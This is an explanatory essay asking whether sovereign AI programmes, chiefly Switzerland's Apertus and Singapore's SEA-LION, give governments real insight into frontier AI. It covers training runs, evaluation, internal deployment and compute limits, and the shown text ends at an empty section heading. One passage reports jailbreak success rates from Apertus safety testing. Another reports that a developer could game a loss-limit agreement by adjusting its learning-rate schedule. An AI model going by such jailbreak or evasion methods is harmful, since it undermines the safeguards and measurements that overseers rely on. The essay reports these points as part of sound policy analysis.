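# Do Sovereign AI Programmes Give Governments First-Hand Knowledge of Frontier AI?

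## What sovereign AI programmes are and what governments could learn from them

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort to gain national control over some part of artificial intelligence, such as computing power, models or data. These programmes multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They range from supercomputers for university researchers to language models for Khmer and Lao. They appeal most to countries outside the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build nearly all top-ranked systems.

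The term "sovereign AI" has no settled meaning. Brookings (2026) treats "AI sovereignty" as a combination of strategic, economic and cultural autonomy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the World Economic Forum stresses less reliance on foreign technology, while IBM refers to control over a whole technology stack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, needed a narrower definition to count projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* includes an initiative if it has government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic computing, models or data.

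These programmes could affect what governments know about AI as well as how much of it they control. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models, reports that company chiefs and independent experts suggest artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human reasoning in all areas) could arrive by 2030. Governments have to decide how far to believe this, and a few American firms hold much of the evidence. A state that trains, funds or hosts AI might hope to gain first-hand knowledge from its own work, tests or records, and so depend less on what developers tell it.

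### Compute, models and data

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. A compute project may be a data centre, a supercomputer or a scheme that gives researchers time on chips owned by someone else. A data project assembles national datasets or builds a platform for sharing them. Two model projects can involve very different work.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, developers train the model on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) to predict what comes next. In post-training, they turn it into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for solving problems and training it to refuse harmful requests.

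A project that trains a model "from scratch" does its own pretraining. Other projects start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and train it further on local text, which takes far less computing. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments whose contributors include builders of the Swiss and Singaporean national models, gives figures for both approaches. Switzerland's Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, took about 15 trillion tokens and some 6 million hours of work by graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. A 70-billion-parameter version of Singapore's SEA-LION, which started from Meta's Llama, took about 200 billion tokens of further pretraining and roughly 76,000 GPU-hours in all, about one-eightieth of the GPU time used for Apertus.

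The Singaporean team also inherited Meta's decisions about architecture and basic training data. Lu and colleagues point out that most models called "open source" are in practice only open-weight, and that their developers do not disclose parts of the training process and data. A government that adapts such a model therefore has an incomplete record of how it was made.

### The scale of the effort

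CNAS found one sovereign AI project in January 2023. By August 2026, its report *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 projects in 67 countries. These are about a third of the world's countries and produce 90% of economic output outside the United States and China. The effort is broad but rather thin, since two-fifths of the countries back just one project, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed.

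Infrastructure projects made up 80% of those CNAS added to its index in the first half of 2026, compared with 59% of the whole index. Model projects make up 32% of the index and data projects 9%. This balance matters for a government that wants to understand AI, because people who run a cluster learn how to run clusters, but they learn about models only if someone with the right skills uses the machines to study them. Christoph (2026) remarks in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* that a data centre produces little of value if no laboratory uses it.

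About 40% of model projects now train from scratch, the highest share so far. The index's page lists 21 such projects among roughly 63, which is closer to a third. The difference may come from projects that do not disclose their method. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, found ten of these among the 50 model projects in an earlier edition of the index. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Some from-scratch models are larger, such as a 519-billion-parameter model from South Korea's SK Telecom. Still, CNAS judges that every one of these models lags far behind the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

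CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the methodology paper, sets a deliberately low minimum project size of $2 million of public money for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data where a government discloses the budget. It is stricter about official commitment, requiring a formal instrument such as a contract, a grant or a published strategy. It excludes verbal endorsements, pure regulation and routine purchases of commercial AI, as well as the United States and China. The index counts projects that a government has only announced alongside those in operation, and CNAS warns that some may never materialise.

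The index records each project's hardware, parameters, training data, budget, partners and licence. It has no field for how many public employees worked on a model, what they learned or whether a ministry ever used the model. The total of 184 is therefore at most a count of the times a government might have learned something.

Lu and colleagues also use "government" broadly, to cover ministries, state-backed research bodies, and private firms over which the state has enough leverage to put national aims first, so some of the people who do the work are further from policymakers than others. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) sorts programmes by this relationship: some governments contract the work out, some fund networks of universities, some hold stakes in companies that do it, and some build and run the systems themselves. Under India's compute scheme, ten bidding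 companies supplied more than 18,000 GPUs and kept ownership of them. In New York State's Empire AI, the state pays and university scientists guide the technical decisions. The engineer who finds out why a training run failed may therefore work for a university or a telecoms company, while the ministry that paid for the run may receive only a progress report.

### Four kinds of knowledge

A government might want to know at least four things about advanced AI, and a programme that provides one of them may not help with the others.

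A government might want to know how developers of advanced models mix training data, keep thousands of chips working together and recover when a run goes wrong. Published reports cover some of this, but Lu and colleagues caution that many of the most effective techniques remain proprietary or poorly documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers leave undisclosed much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal tests.

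The easiest knowledge to get is what the leading released models can do. Anyone with an account can test them, and user reports, academic studies and competitors' scrutiny provide further evidence. But the public product can be a poor guide to the same model inside the company, where it may have fewer restrictions and wider access than it does for any outside customer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and how companies may let internal systems read proprietary code or launch training runs.

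Another kind of knowledge concerns which systems developers have not released and how fast they are progressing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* finds growing evidence that companies use new systems internally before release, sometimes for a long time, and that they may have strong reasons to keep future systems entirely internal. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators then lose the usual outside signals and cannot reliably determine which systems exist, what they can do or what staff use them for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that the industry has no standard procedure for disclosing such models.

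New laws help a little. California and New York require developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use, but without the underlying test data or independent verification. The European Union asks for detailed reports when a general-purpose model reaches the market, but for systems used only internally, its main document is a high-level safety framework. Kwon and Casper contrast these rules with those for nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. A ministry in Japan or India has no legal right even to California's summaries.

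Finally, a government might want to know developers' plans, such as how much compute they intend to buy, which models they might withhold and which countries they intend to serve. Some of these plans are public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has announced a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Governments can learn what a company intends from such an announcement, but not how close it is to succeeding.

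Unreleased progress matters most for judging executives' claims about when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that would change economies and states about as deeply as industrialisation did. Such forecasts depend on how capable a firm's best system is today and how quickly it is improving. Outsiders learn the first late and have to infer the second from a series of releases. If the length of task a firm's best model can finish doubles every four months, and its internal model is eight months ahead of its public one, then even a ministry that tests the public model carefully will measure a task length only a quarter of the internal model's. Its tests also cannot yet show whether progress sped up during those eight months.

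Some executives expect the pace of AI progress to change because AI now helps to build AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has reported that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. Forecasts depend heavily on whether this speeds up research by a tenth or by a factor of three, and the evidence is in internal logs and experiments. Experience of training models would help an official to ask Amodei better questions, and a list of company plans would show what Anthropic hopes for, but a government would still need access to the internal evidence to know the size of the speed-up. That access would let it check whether the reported trend exists, though people could still disagree about whether the trend will continue.

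### The stated aims

Governments seldom cite first-hand knowledge of frontier AI as their reason for spending on sovereign AI. CNAS lists security, the economy, culture and autonomy as the main drivers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a study of national strategies, finds much the same motives, along with better public services and a stronger position between the United States and China. According to the study, only those two countries seek to dominate the frontier.

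Many programmes in Asia and Europe aim to serve local languages. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Singapore's SEA-LION, for example, serve languages that American and Chinese models cover badly. Other governments want legal control over their data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data wherever they store it, and a Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that such foreign claims put Canada's data sovereignty at risk. Governments also worry about losing access to foreign providers, and CNAS attributes the rise in models trained from scratch to this fear. Nearly all the strategies also hope for industrial benefits. Vietnam wants to be among the top four countries in its region for AI research and applications by 2030, and Japan expects AI to help offset its shrinking workforce.

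Some programmes have no clear purpose. Christoph complains that what the budgets are supposed to buy "is often left unstated", and he points out that Jensen Huang, one advocate of sovereign AI, stands to gain from it. Huang has urged governments since early 2024 to produce their own AI at home, and his company, Nvidia, is the main seller of the chips they would need.

Singapore comes closest to naming knowledge as a goal. A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023), the launch statement for the country's national language-model programme, promised a deeper understanding of how large language models work. IMDA's programme page, *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, still lists that aim, alongside training skilled people, fostering an AI industry and serving the region's languages. Lu and colleagues give "capability building", meaning in-house expertise in training such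 models, as Singapore's main motive for SEA-LION, ahead of worries about sending sensitive material to foreign services. In Switzerland, the arrival of a large public supercomputer prompted Apertus, and the team wanted to find out whether such a machine could support AI work at frontier scale.

All of this concerns the ability to build models oneself. An engineer who has trained a 7-billion-parameter model, as the first SEA-LION team did, understands language models far better than one who has only read about them. Concluding that the engineer also knows what OpenAI or Anthropic can do requires a further argument, which the Singaporean and Swiss accounts do not contain.

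### Advocates and sceptics

A few authors argue outright that building AI makes a government better informed. Sitaraman and Parek hold that public projects make officials more expert in deciding what to contract out and have "positive spillovers into regulatory capacity", whereas outsourcing will "invariably" reduce the state's knowledge of AI systems. An earlier paper on the United States, *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), claims that public employees who build AI could also evaluate private companies' services more accurately. Chatham House similarly suggests that middle powers can better understand the capabilities and risks of emerging AI, and anticipate disruption, by developing technical skill in selected areas.

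The two American papers rely largely on the history of government computing, in which agencies that handed everything to contractors lost the ability to tell good work from bad. That history is a reasonable basis for expecting better procurement, but it is weaker evidence about the frontier, where officials would be judging systems much larger than anything the public team has built, and some that the team has never seen. Neither paper claims that a public builder would find out what unreleased systems American companies have.

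Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, argues that calls for public AI treat hiring and keeping leading experts as a matter of "cutting a bigger check" and show no grasp of how government work differs from industry. If he is right, governments may lose the knowledge when staff leave. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in the Tony Blair Institute report *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, consider it "neither feasible nor necessary" for most countries to replicate frontier-scale capability, and would prioritise secure access to the best foreign models. But they also want governments to invest in people who can evaluate AI systems, so they disagree with advocates of sovereign AI programmes mostly about how a state should acquire such people.

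Christoph would judge each project by the bargaining power it brings. He therefore counts Apertus as research spending rather than sovereignty spending, because Switzerland gave the model away and has nothing to withhold. He gives projects no separate credit for the knowledge they produce, but he suggests that governments write training for their own engineers into supply contracts, since they often become dependent on a supplier once only its staff can run the system. Neither he nor the advocates check whether governments that have built models judged developers' claims better than governments that have not.

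## What a public team learns by training its own model

The case for learning by building rests mainly on research about companies. In 1989 the scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's research spending both produces inventions and helps the firm understand what others discover. They developed the idea in 1990 under the name "absorptive capacity". Tran (2026) summarises it as the ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and institutional learning. A firm's existing knowledge shapes what it can absorb, so the capacity takes time to build. Applied to states, the theory predicts that a government whose people have trained a language model will learn more from a developer's technical report or briefing than one whose people have only used such models.

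Part of the reason is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. A technical report may state the settings that worked, but it seldom lists all those that failed or explains how the engineers noticed that a run was going wrong.

Lu and colleagues warn governments about "capability debt". They argue that skill in training models comes from hands-on runs, partnerships, working data pipelines and lessons from failure, so a country that delays will find it harder to catch up even if computing gets cheaper. They also see "option value" in small early projects. A government that pays for a pilot training run, a national set of tests or a prototype cluster can scale up later if its priorities change, without having committed to a full-scale model.

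The paper does not estimate the size of the debt or the value of the option. A government might sensibly buy now and build in a few years, since the paper itself reports that training costs have fallen steeply, open models keep improving and technical reports have become more transparent. The choice depends on how much of the know-how a government can get only by doing the work, and on how long that know-how stays useful.

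### From raw text to a finished model

Switzerland's Apertus is a good case because its builders published their code, data recipes and many of their mistakes. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, trained models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. Training the larger model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations on up to 4,096 GPUs.

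The Swiss team began with openly available text and removed every website whose owner had, by January 2025, told the main AI crawlers to stay away. It applied these refusals retroactively to copies of the web that others had collected in earlier years, and it also filtered out personal details and toxic passages. According to Lu and colleagues, even defining the rules took a lot of time. Material on rural farming or the lives of migrant workers was not online, so Singapore's SEA-LION team gathered it in field interviews. Owners of copyrighted text also expected higher prices after well-publicised lawsuits. A government that has been through this has some idea of how much time and money an opt-out rule or a licensing duty requires, which helps it assess a developer's claim that such a rule is unworkable.

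Before the main run, the Swiss team tested design changes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each trial needed about one seven-thousandth of the compute of the final 70-billion-parameter run. The team compared the trials by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A standard design based on Meta's Llama reached a loss of 2.037. A different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) lowered it to 2.002, and a different activation function (a small formula inside each layer) lowered it to 1.997. Two other changes made almost no difference.

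The team then combined the successful changes in a 3-billion-parameter model. Its loss fell from 1.906 to 1.843, and the new design needed 30–40% fewer tokens to match the old one. People who have run such trials learn to judge how much a small drop in loss matters.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also used small runs to compare their design with OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. For the first 20,000 steps, they trained their design on the same text as OLMo 2, in the same order. It reached the same loss with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion. This is a practical form of absorptive capacity, and it was possible only because the Allen Institute had released its training data, which the leading American companies do not do.

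Most of the trouble in the main run came from hardware and system software. A fault in the GPU driver made performance unpredictable, an error in the Linux kernel crashed whole nodes, and storage was too slow until the team moved to flash drives. Because the engineers expected a failure every few hours, they saved the model's state every 250 steps. They chose this interval using a standard formula, in which the best interval grows with the square root of the product of the time a save takes and the average time between failures. At full scale and speed, 250 steps took about 24 minutes, so a crash just before a save would waste about 1,600 GPU-hours.

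An outsider could have expected this from published work. Lu and colleagues cite Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3 model, whose training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The team could learn which parts of Alps would fail only from practice, but much of that knowledge has little use outside that one machine in Lugano. The more widely useful lesson may be organisational, since the fixes required researchers, supercomputer staff and outside suppliers to work together.

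Two other episodes make a better case for tacit knowledge. Late in the run, the Swiss team switched from a 16-bit number format to an 8-bit one, FP8. Throughput rose by about 26%, but after some 300 billion tokens the loss jumped and the team had to switch back. Several team members had published research on FP8 training, and DeepSeek had already described using it for a much larger model. The format may not have suited the Apertus design, in which case the team lacked knowledge about this one model rather than a general skill. Either way, reading that FP8 had worked elsewhere did not enable the team to make it work for Apertus.

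The other episode concerned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it near the end of training and see a clear improvement. The 8-billion-parameter model improved as expected, but the 70-billion-parameter model barely did. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's peak rate too low, but say the cause remains unclear. They had no time to work out how the best rate changes with model size. Small trials can therefore mislead even a careful team, and lessons from a 70-billion-parameter model may not hold for far larger systems.

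In post-training, the Swiss team used examples in 149 languages, rejected datasets with restrictive licences and drew on a written charter of values to guide answers on controversial topics. Singapore's team post-trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 12.3 million instruction-and-answer pairs in English and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages. People who have done this work know how much a developer can change a model's behaviour after pretraining. They are less likely to assume that the version a company's staff use will refuse the same requests as its public chatbot.

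When both teams tested their finished models, they found reasons to be careful with scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found faults in existing safety tests, including one that wrongly marked a response as toxic. To run another test entirely on their own machines, they cut it to a tenth of its size and changed the model that judged the answers, so they could no longer compare their results with the standard ones. In their tests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded against the larger Apertus model 36% of the time, compared with 10% for a similar-sized model from Alibaba and 42% for one from Meta. The team also manually checked subjects such as weapons and medical disinformation, and found room for improvement but nothing they thought serious enough to delay the release.

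Singapore's SEA-LION team had to build its own benchmark, SEA-HELM. Lu and colleagues report that no good tests existed for Lao or Khmer, or for extended conversations in Malay and Tagalog. Developers often save labour by having a language model mark the answers, but that requires a model that already understands the language. Evaluation is the step with the most direct use in government, because an official who has helped to build a benchmark will know to ask a company who marked the answers and whether it ran the whole test.

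### Singapore's change of course

AI Singapore, the state-backed body behind SEA-LION, started the project after a national decision in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release. It pretrained its own models partly because the licence for Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use and the team wanted companies to adopt its work, but the larger aim was to gain practice. Lu and colleagues call the first version, released in late 2023, a proof of concept, in which the team pretrained models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to learn the whole process.

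By the time of SEA-LION's second version, the team had a wider choice of open models with permissive licences. Leading developers were also training on far more text than the team could lawfully use. The team stopped pretraining from scratch and instead continued training other developers' models on regional text, first at 8 billion parameters and then, in the third version, at 70 billion. Users in the region found large models too expensive to run, so the team reduced the fourth version to 27 billion. It had also decided that SEA-LION did not need to compete directly with frontier models.

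This history fits the option-value argument fairly well. Singapore started small, acquired a team, and was able to revise its plans as the market changed. It is harder to tell whether the two small pretrained models were essential. CNAS finds that most sovereign model projects with a known base adapt a foreign open-weight model, and that three-fifths of those foreign bases are American. Lu and colleagues do not compare Singapore with a country that adapted a foreign model from the start, so their account cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of having a competent team at work for several years.

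A team that only adapts models misses several of the lessons described above. It usually inherits the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, along with the architecture and basic data. It never has to find out how the best learning rate changes with model size. It also has fewer hardware problems. Singapore's 70-billion-parameter version used 64 GPUs of one type and 128 of another, while Apertus used up to 4,096. If chips fail at the same rate in both places, a job on 192 GPUs would run for days between failures.

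Adapting an existing model still involves gathering data, post-training and evaluation, the work closest to what a ministry needs for judging a released product. A government that mainly wants to test American models may therefore get most of the benefit from adaptation, with about one-eightieth of the GPU time. Adaptation prepares it less well to judge developers' claims about pretraining.

DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, or 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 each. Lu and colleagues caution that such figures often cover only the final run, and they cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of that run. An engineer who has run failed trials would probably make this correction without prompting. But an official can also learn it in an afternoon by reading Lu and colleagues, without training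 a model.

A team that adapts an open-weight model also cannot trace odd behaviour back to training data it has never seen. Singapore has partly solved this problem. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that AI Singapore has based one version of SEA-LION on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told her that full openness matters for research when "you need to know exactly what data was used and how it was trained". Singapore can therefore study a pretraining process that Switzerland paid for, although it did not make the decisions or deal with the failures itself.

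The builders' advice to others weakens the case for training from scratch. Looking back, Lu and colleagues call full pretraining extremely costly and recommend that governments short of money or experts concentrate on post-training. They also recommend following designs that have worked in published papers and successful open models. If that advice is good, much of the useful knowledge is already published, and practice mainly adds the ability to apply it.

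### How quickly the know-how ages

Major commercial providers often replace or retire a model within months to about a year, and Lu and colleagues add that training methods and tools also change quickly. Apertus was already behind when it appeared in September 2025. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that works extensively with the model, told Ibrahim that the first version trailed the best American systems by around two years. This is one engineer's estimate, but the original 70-billion-parameter model also scored well below open-weight models of similar size in the team's own benchmarks for programming, mathematics and reasoning.

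The design was also dated. Apertus is a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent large models use a "mixture of experts", which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. The Swiss researchers had studied this approach and judged it too risky for their first run. DeepSeek used it, together with FP8, to train a 671-billion-parameter model on about as much text as Apertus in less than half the GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the chips were different, but a Swiss engineer who reasoned only from experience with Apertus would still overestimate how much computing a given level of capability requires, and might therefore doubt a true claim of rapid progress.

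Some of the knowledge should last longer because it does not depend on the current architecture, such as the habit of asking how a developer ran a test and the knowledge that small trials may not predict a large run. The exact settings and the patches for particular drivers lose their value first, but they are much of what distinguishes someone who has done the work from someone who has read about it carefully.

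A team can keep its skills current by continuing to train models, as the Swiss did with Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026. Public AI, which hosts the model internationally, says in its announcement, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, that the team continued pretraining its earlier models, the smaller on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds that the new version handles images and audio, reasons better and uses software tools better. The team has also produced 16 compact models, which gave it practice in distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

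Gaps remain in the areas where commercial systems have improved fastest. Damiano Binaghi, who leads deep learning at Artificialy, told Ibrahim that Apertus 1.5 still trails other open-weight models at carrying out multi-step tasks on its own.

The team has also had little contact with ordinary users. The researchers first got direct feedback from real-world use a year after the first release, through an agreement under which the Swiss technology company Proton offers Apertus 1.5 in its chatbot (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). A company with a popular chatbot gets such feedback every day and can use it to decide what to train next, a part of model-building that a public project can easily miss altogether.

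If know-how ages at this rate, one early project will not keep a country's options open for long. The capability-debt argument then supports a permanent team with regular training runs, a much larger commitment than the small pilots that Lu and colleagues recommend. In Switzerland, training a public model already competes with other science for computing resources. Ibrahim notes that Apertus uses a significant share of the public computing available, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, acknowledges that the allocation is open to debate.

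### Who ends up with the knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms, where the laboratory and the managers who need its advice belong to one organisation. Tran warns that a country is different because its institutions disagree about aims and no single management can tell them all to share what they know. Tran argues that knowledge becomes a public capability only if it reaches someone outside the body that first acquired it who has the authority to act. The expertise must also outlast the original project. Tran assembled the literature selectively and proposes these conditions without measuring them, so they are better used as a checklist than as findings.

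Apertus does poorly on the first condition, judging by its published list of contributors. All 17 members of the core team that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list were at EPFL or ETH Zurich, as were most of the other contributors and advisers. The rest came from the national supercomputing centre, other universities, an Austrian research institute and a law firm. The list includes no ministry or regulator. Swiss officials may talk to the researchers, which is easy to arrange in a small country, but having a professor as a good adviser does not make an official able to judge the advice.

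The project also expects many of its people to move on. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes training specialists as one of the project's purposes and notes that few students elsewhere can work on a modern AI model during their studies. More than 100 scientists took part. Swiss companies and perhaps the civil service can hire the students when they graduate, so Switzerland may benefit even if the project loses them, though it benefits much less if they go abroad. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years, and that the best engineers can earn about as much as professional athletes.

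Singapore keeps the work closer to government. State-backed AI Singapore has developed SEA-LION through four versions, giving it time to accumulate experience. A separate public body, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, has built Phoenix, a model that handles government policies and legal documents. This means people who can train a model work inside the administration that will use it. Lu and colleagues do not say whether the two teams exchange staff or lessons, which Tran would count as part of the capability.

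The Swiss canton of Ticino runs an adapted version of Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that this version translates them better than Llama Scout, one of Meta's models. The canton's migration office benefits most. Its staff can see for themselves how well a model handles their own files, without relying on a vendor's benchmark. They do not learn how Apertus was pretrained, but this purpose does not require it.

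Tran would want more than such use as evidence that a government had learned. A record would have to show that a particular piece of knowledge reached an identified decision-maker, who then changed a contract or practice or gave documented reasons for not changing it. For frontier AI, the record might show that a ministry revised its view of an American company's claim after its own model-builders examined the claim. Lu and colleagues, who know both projects from the inside, describe no such case in Singapore or Switzerland.

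## How much of this knowledge carries over to the leading American systems

The Swiss and Singaporean engineers gained their experience on models that trail the best American ones, so their accounts, even if accurate, may not help a government judge what OpenAI or Anthropic has built. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on export controls and cyber security, that small and middle powers can control where models run and how organisations use them, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

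Their subject is dependence on foreign suppliers, so they do not address what a government would learn from a slower, smaller effort. The case that it would learn little about the frontier rests on some combination of four claims: public machines may be too small, the decisive methods may be secret, large models may behave in ways that small ones do not, and the lessons may come too late.

### The size of public machines

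The length of a training run depends on the amount of work and the speed of the machine:

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *u*)

Here *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each chip and *u* the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 35% utilisation, the whole machine would perform 1.9 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations would take it 5.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

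The two assumptions about speed are reasonable. Nvidia also advertises a peak of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic on these chips, but reaching it requires half of a model's weights to be zero in a fixed pattern, so it does not apply to ordinary pretraining. Training Apertus took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations and 6 million GPU-hours on chips of the same generation, which implies utilisation of roughly 31% of peak. Using 8-bit arithmetic would in principle double the peak speed and halve the time, though the Swiss team gained only 26% from it before the run became unstable.

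Twenty months is still optimistic, because it assumes that one project uses every chip and leaves out trial runs. The leading systems would also advance in the meantime. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. On that trend, a frontier run would cost between three and eight times as much by the time the British machine had finished.

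Anthropic weakened this argument in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that some had used far fewer operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A determined government could manage a run of 10²⁵ operations, which would take about two months on Isambard-AI, or one of 3 × 10²⁵, which would take about six.

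The disclosure does not cover every model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the total includes post-training, which makes the figure more striking. But a commenter there points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Governments also cannot check the figure. McCandlish observed that outsiders had generally guessed too high, and only a statement from the company corrected them. Nothing suggests that a country with its own training project had guessed any better.

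Single runs are also only part of what a laboratory does with its chips. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the most detailed account of Kaplan's article, reports that he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Laboratories need it for experiments, generating synthetic training text and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. On Isambard-AI, a trial at one-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations would take six days, so a team with the whole machine to itself could run about sixty a year. Woodward and Rogoyski say two countries control about 90% of frontier computing power. A public team's main handicap may therefore be how few ideas it can test, which limits what it can learn for itself about why one model is better than another.

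### Unpublished methods

If some leading models need no more operations than a national machine can supply, something else must explain much of their advantage. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. For a government that hopes to learn by building, this is a harder problem than a shortage of chips, because it can't buy a method it doesn't know exists.

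The leading developers used to publish far more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the make-up of its training data and the compute used to train it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all of these, along with the architecture, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. IT之家 notes that companies now usually keep training compute confidential for competitive reasons. They rarely share data on pretraining loss either, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

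Even invited inspectors can pass on only part of what they see. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so a foreign ministry can read those conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Full access might not settle matters, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure which was right.

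How much a public team misses depends on how much progress is published. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations per model, the newer text made training 12 times more efficient and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so together they made training roughly 40 times more efficient, using only material that anyone can download. A team that keeps up with open research therefore sees a good deal of progress, but the experiment cannot show how much more the companies have found and kept secret.

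Some companies have recently begun to publish again. In November 2026 OpenAI released the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its computing.

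Governments can learn from these figures how fast the companies are moving, which no national training project could show them. The figures do not explain why progress sped up, and the companies choose what to release. But people who have trained models are well placed to read such data critically. Kaplan warns that if governments or companies agreed to a limit on loss, a developer could make its own figure look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training. The Swiss team saw this adjustment clearly improve its smaller model but barely change its larger one. Someone from that team would know to ask how a company had handled it, but an official without that experience might not.

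Such a reader would also need to understand what pretraining loss does not measure. In Kaplan's data, as 机器之心 reports them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan attributes such jumps to large-scale reinforcement learning, for which Anthropic maintains thousands of practice environments.

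The post-training of SEA-LION and the first Apertus relied heavily on example answers in many languages, so it gave the engineers little practice with reinforcement learning, the stage in which the commercial systems gained so much. A government that wanted its team to understand recent American progress would probably do better to fund reinforcement learning on an existing open-weight model than another pretraining run.

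### Effects that appear only in large runs

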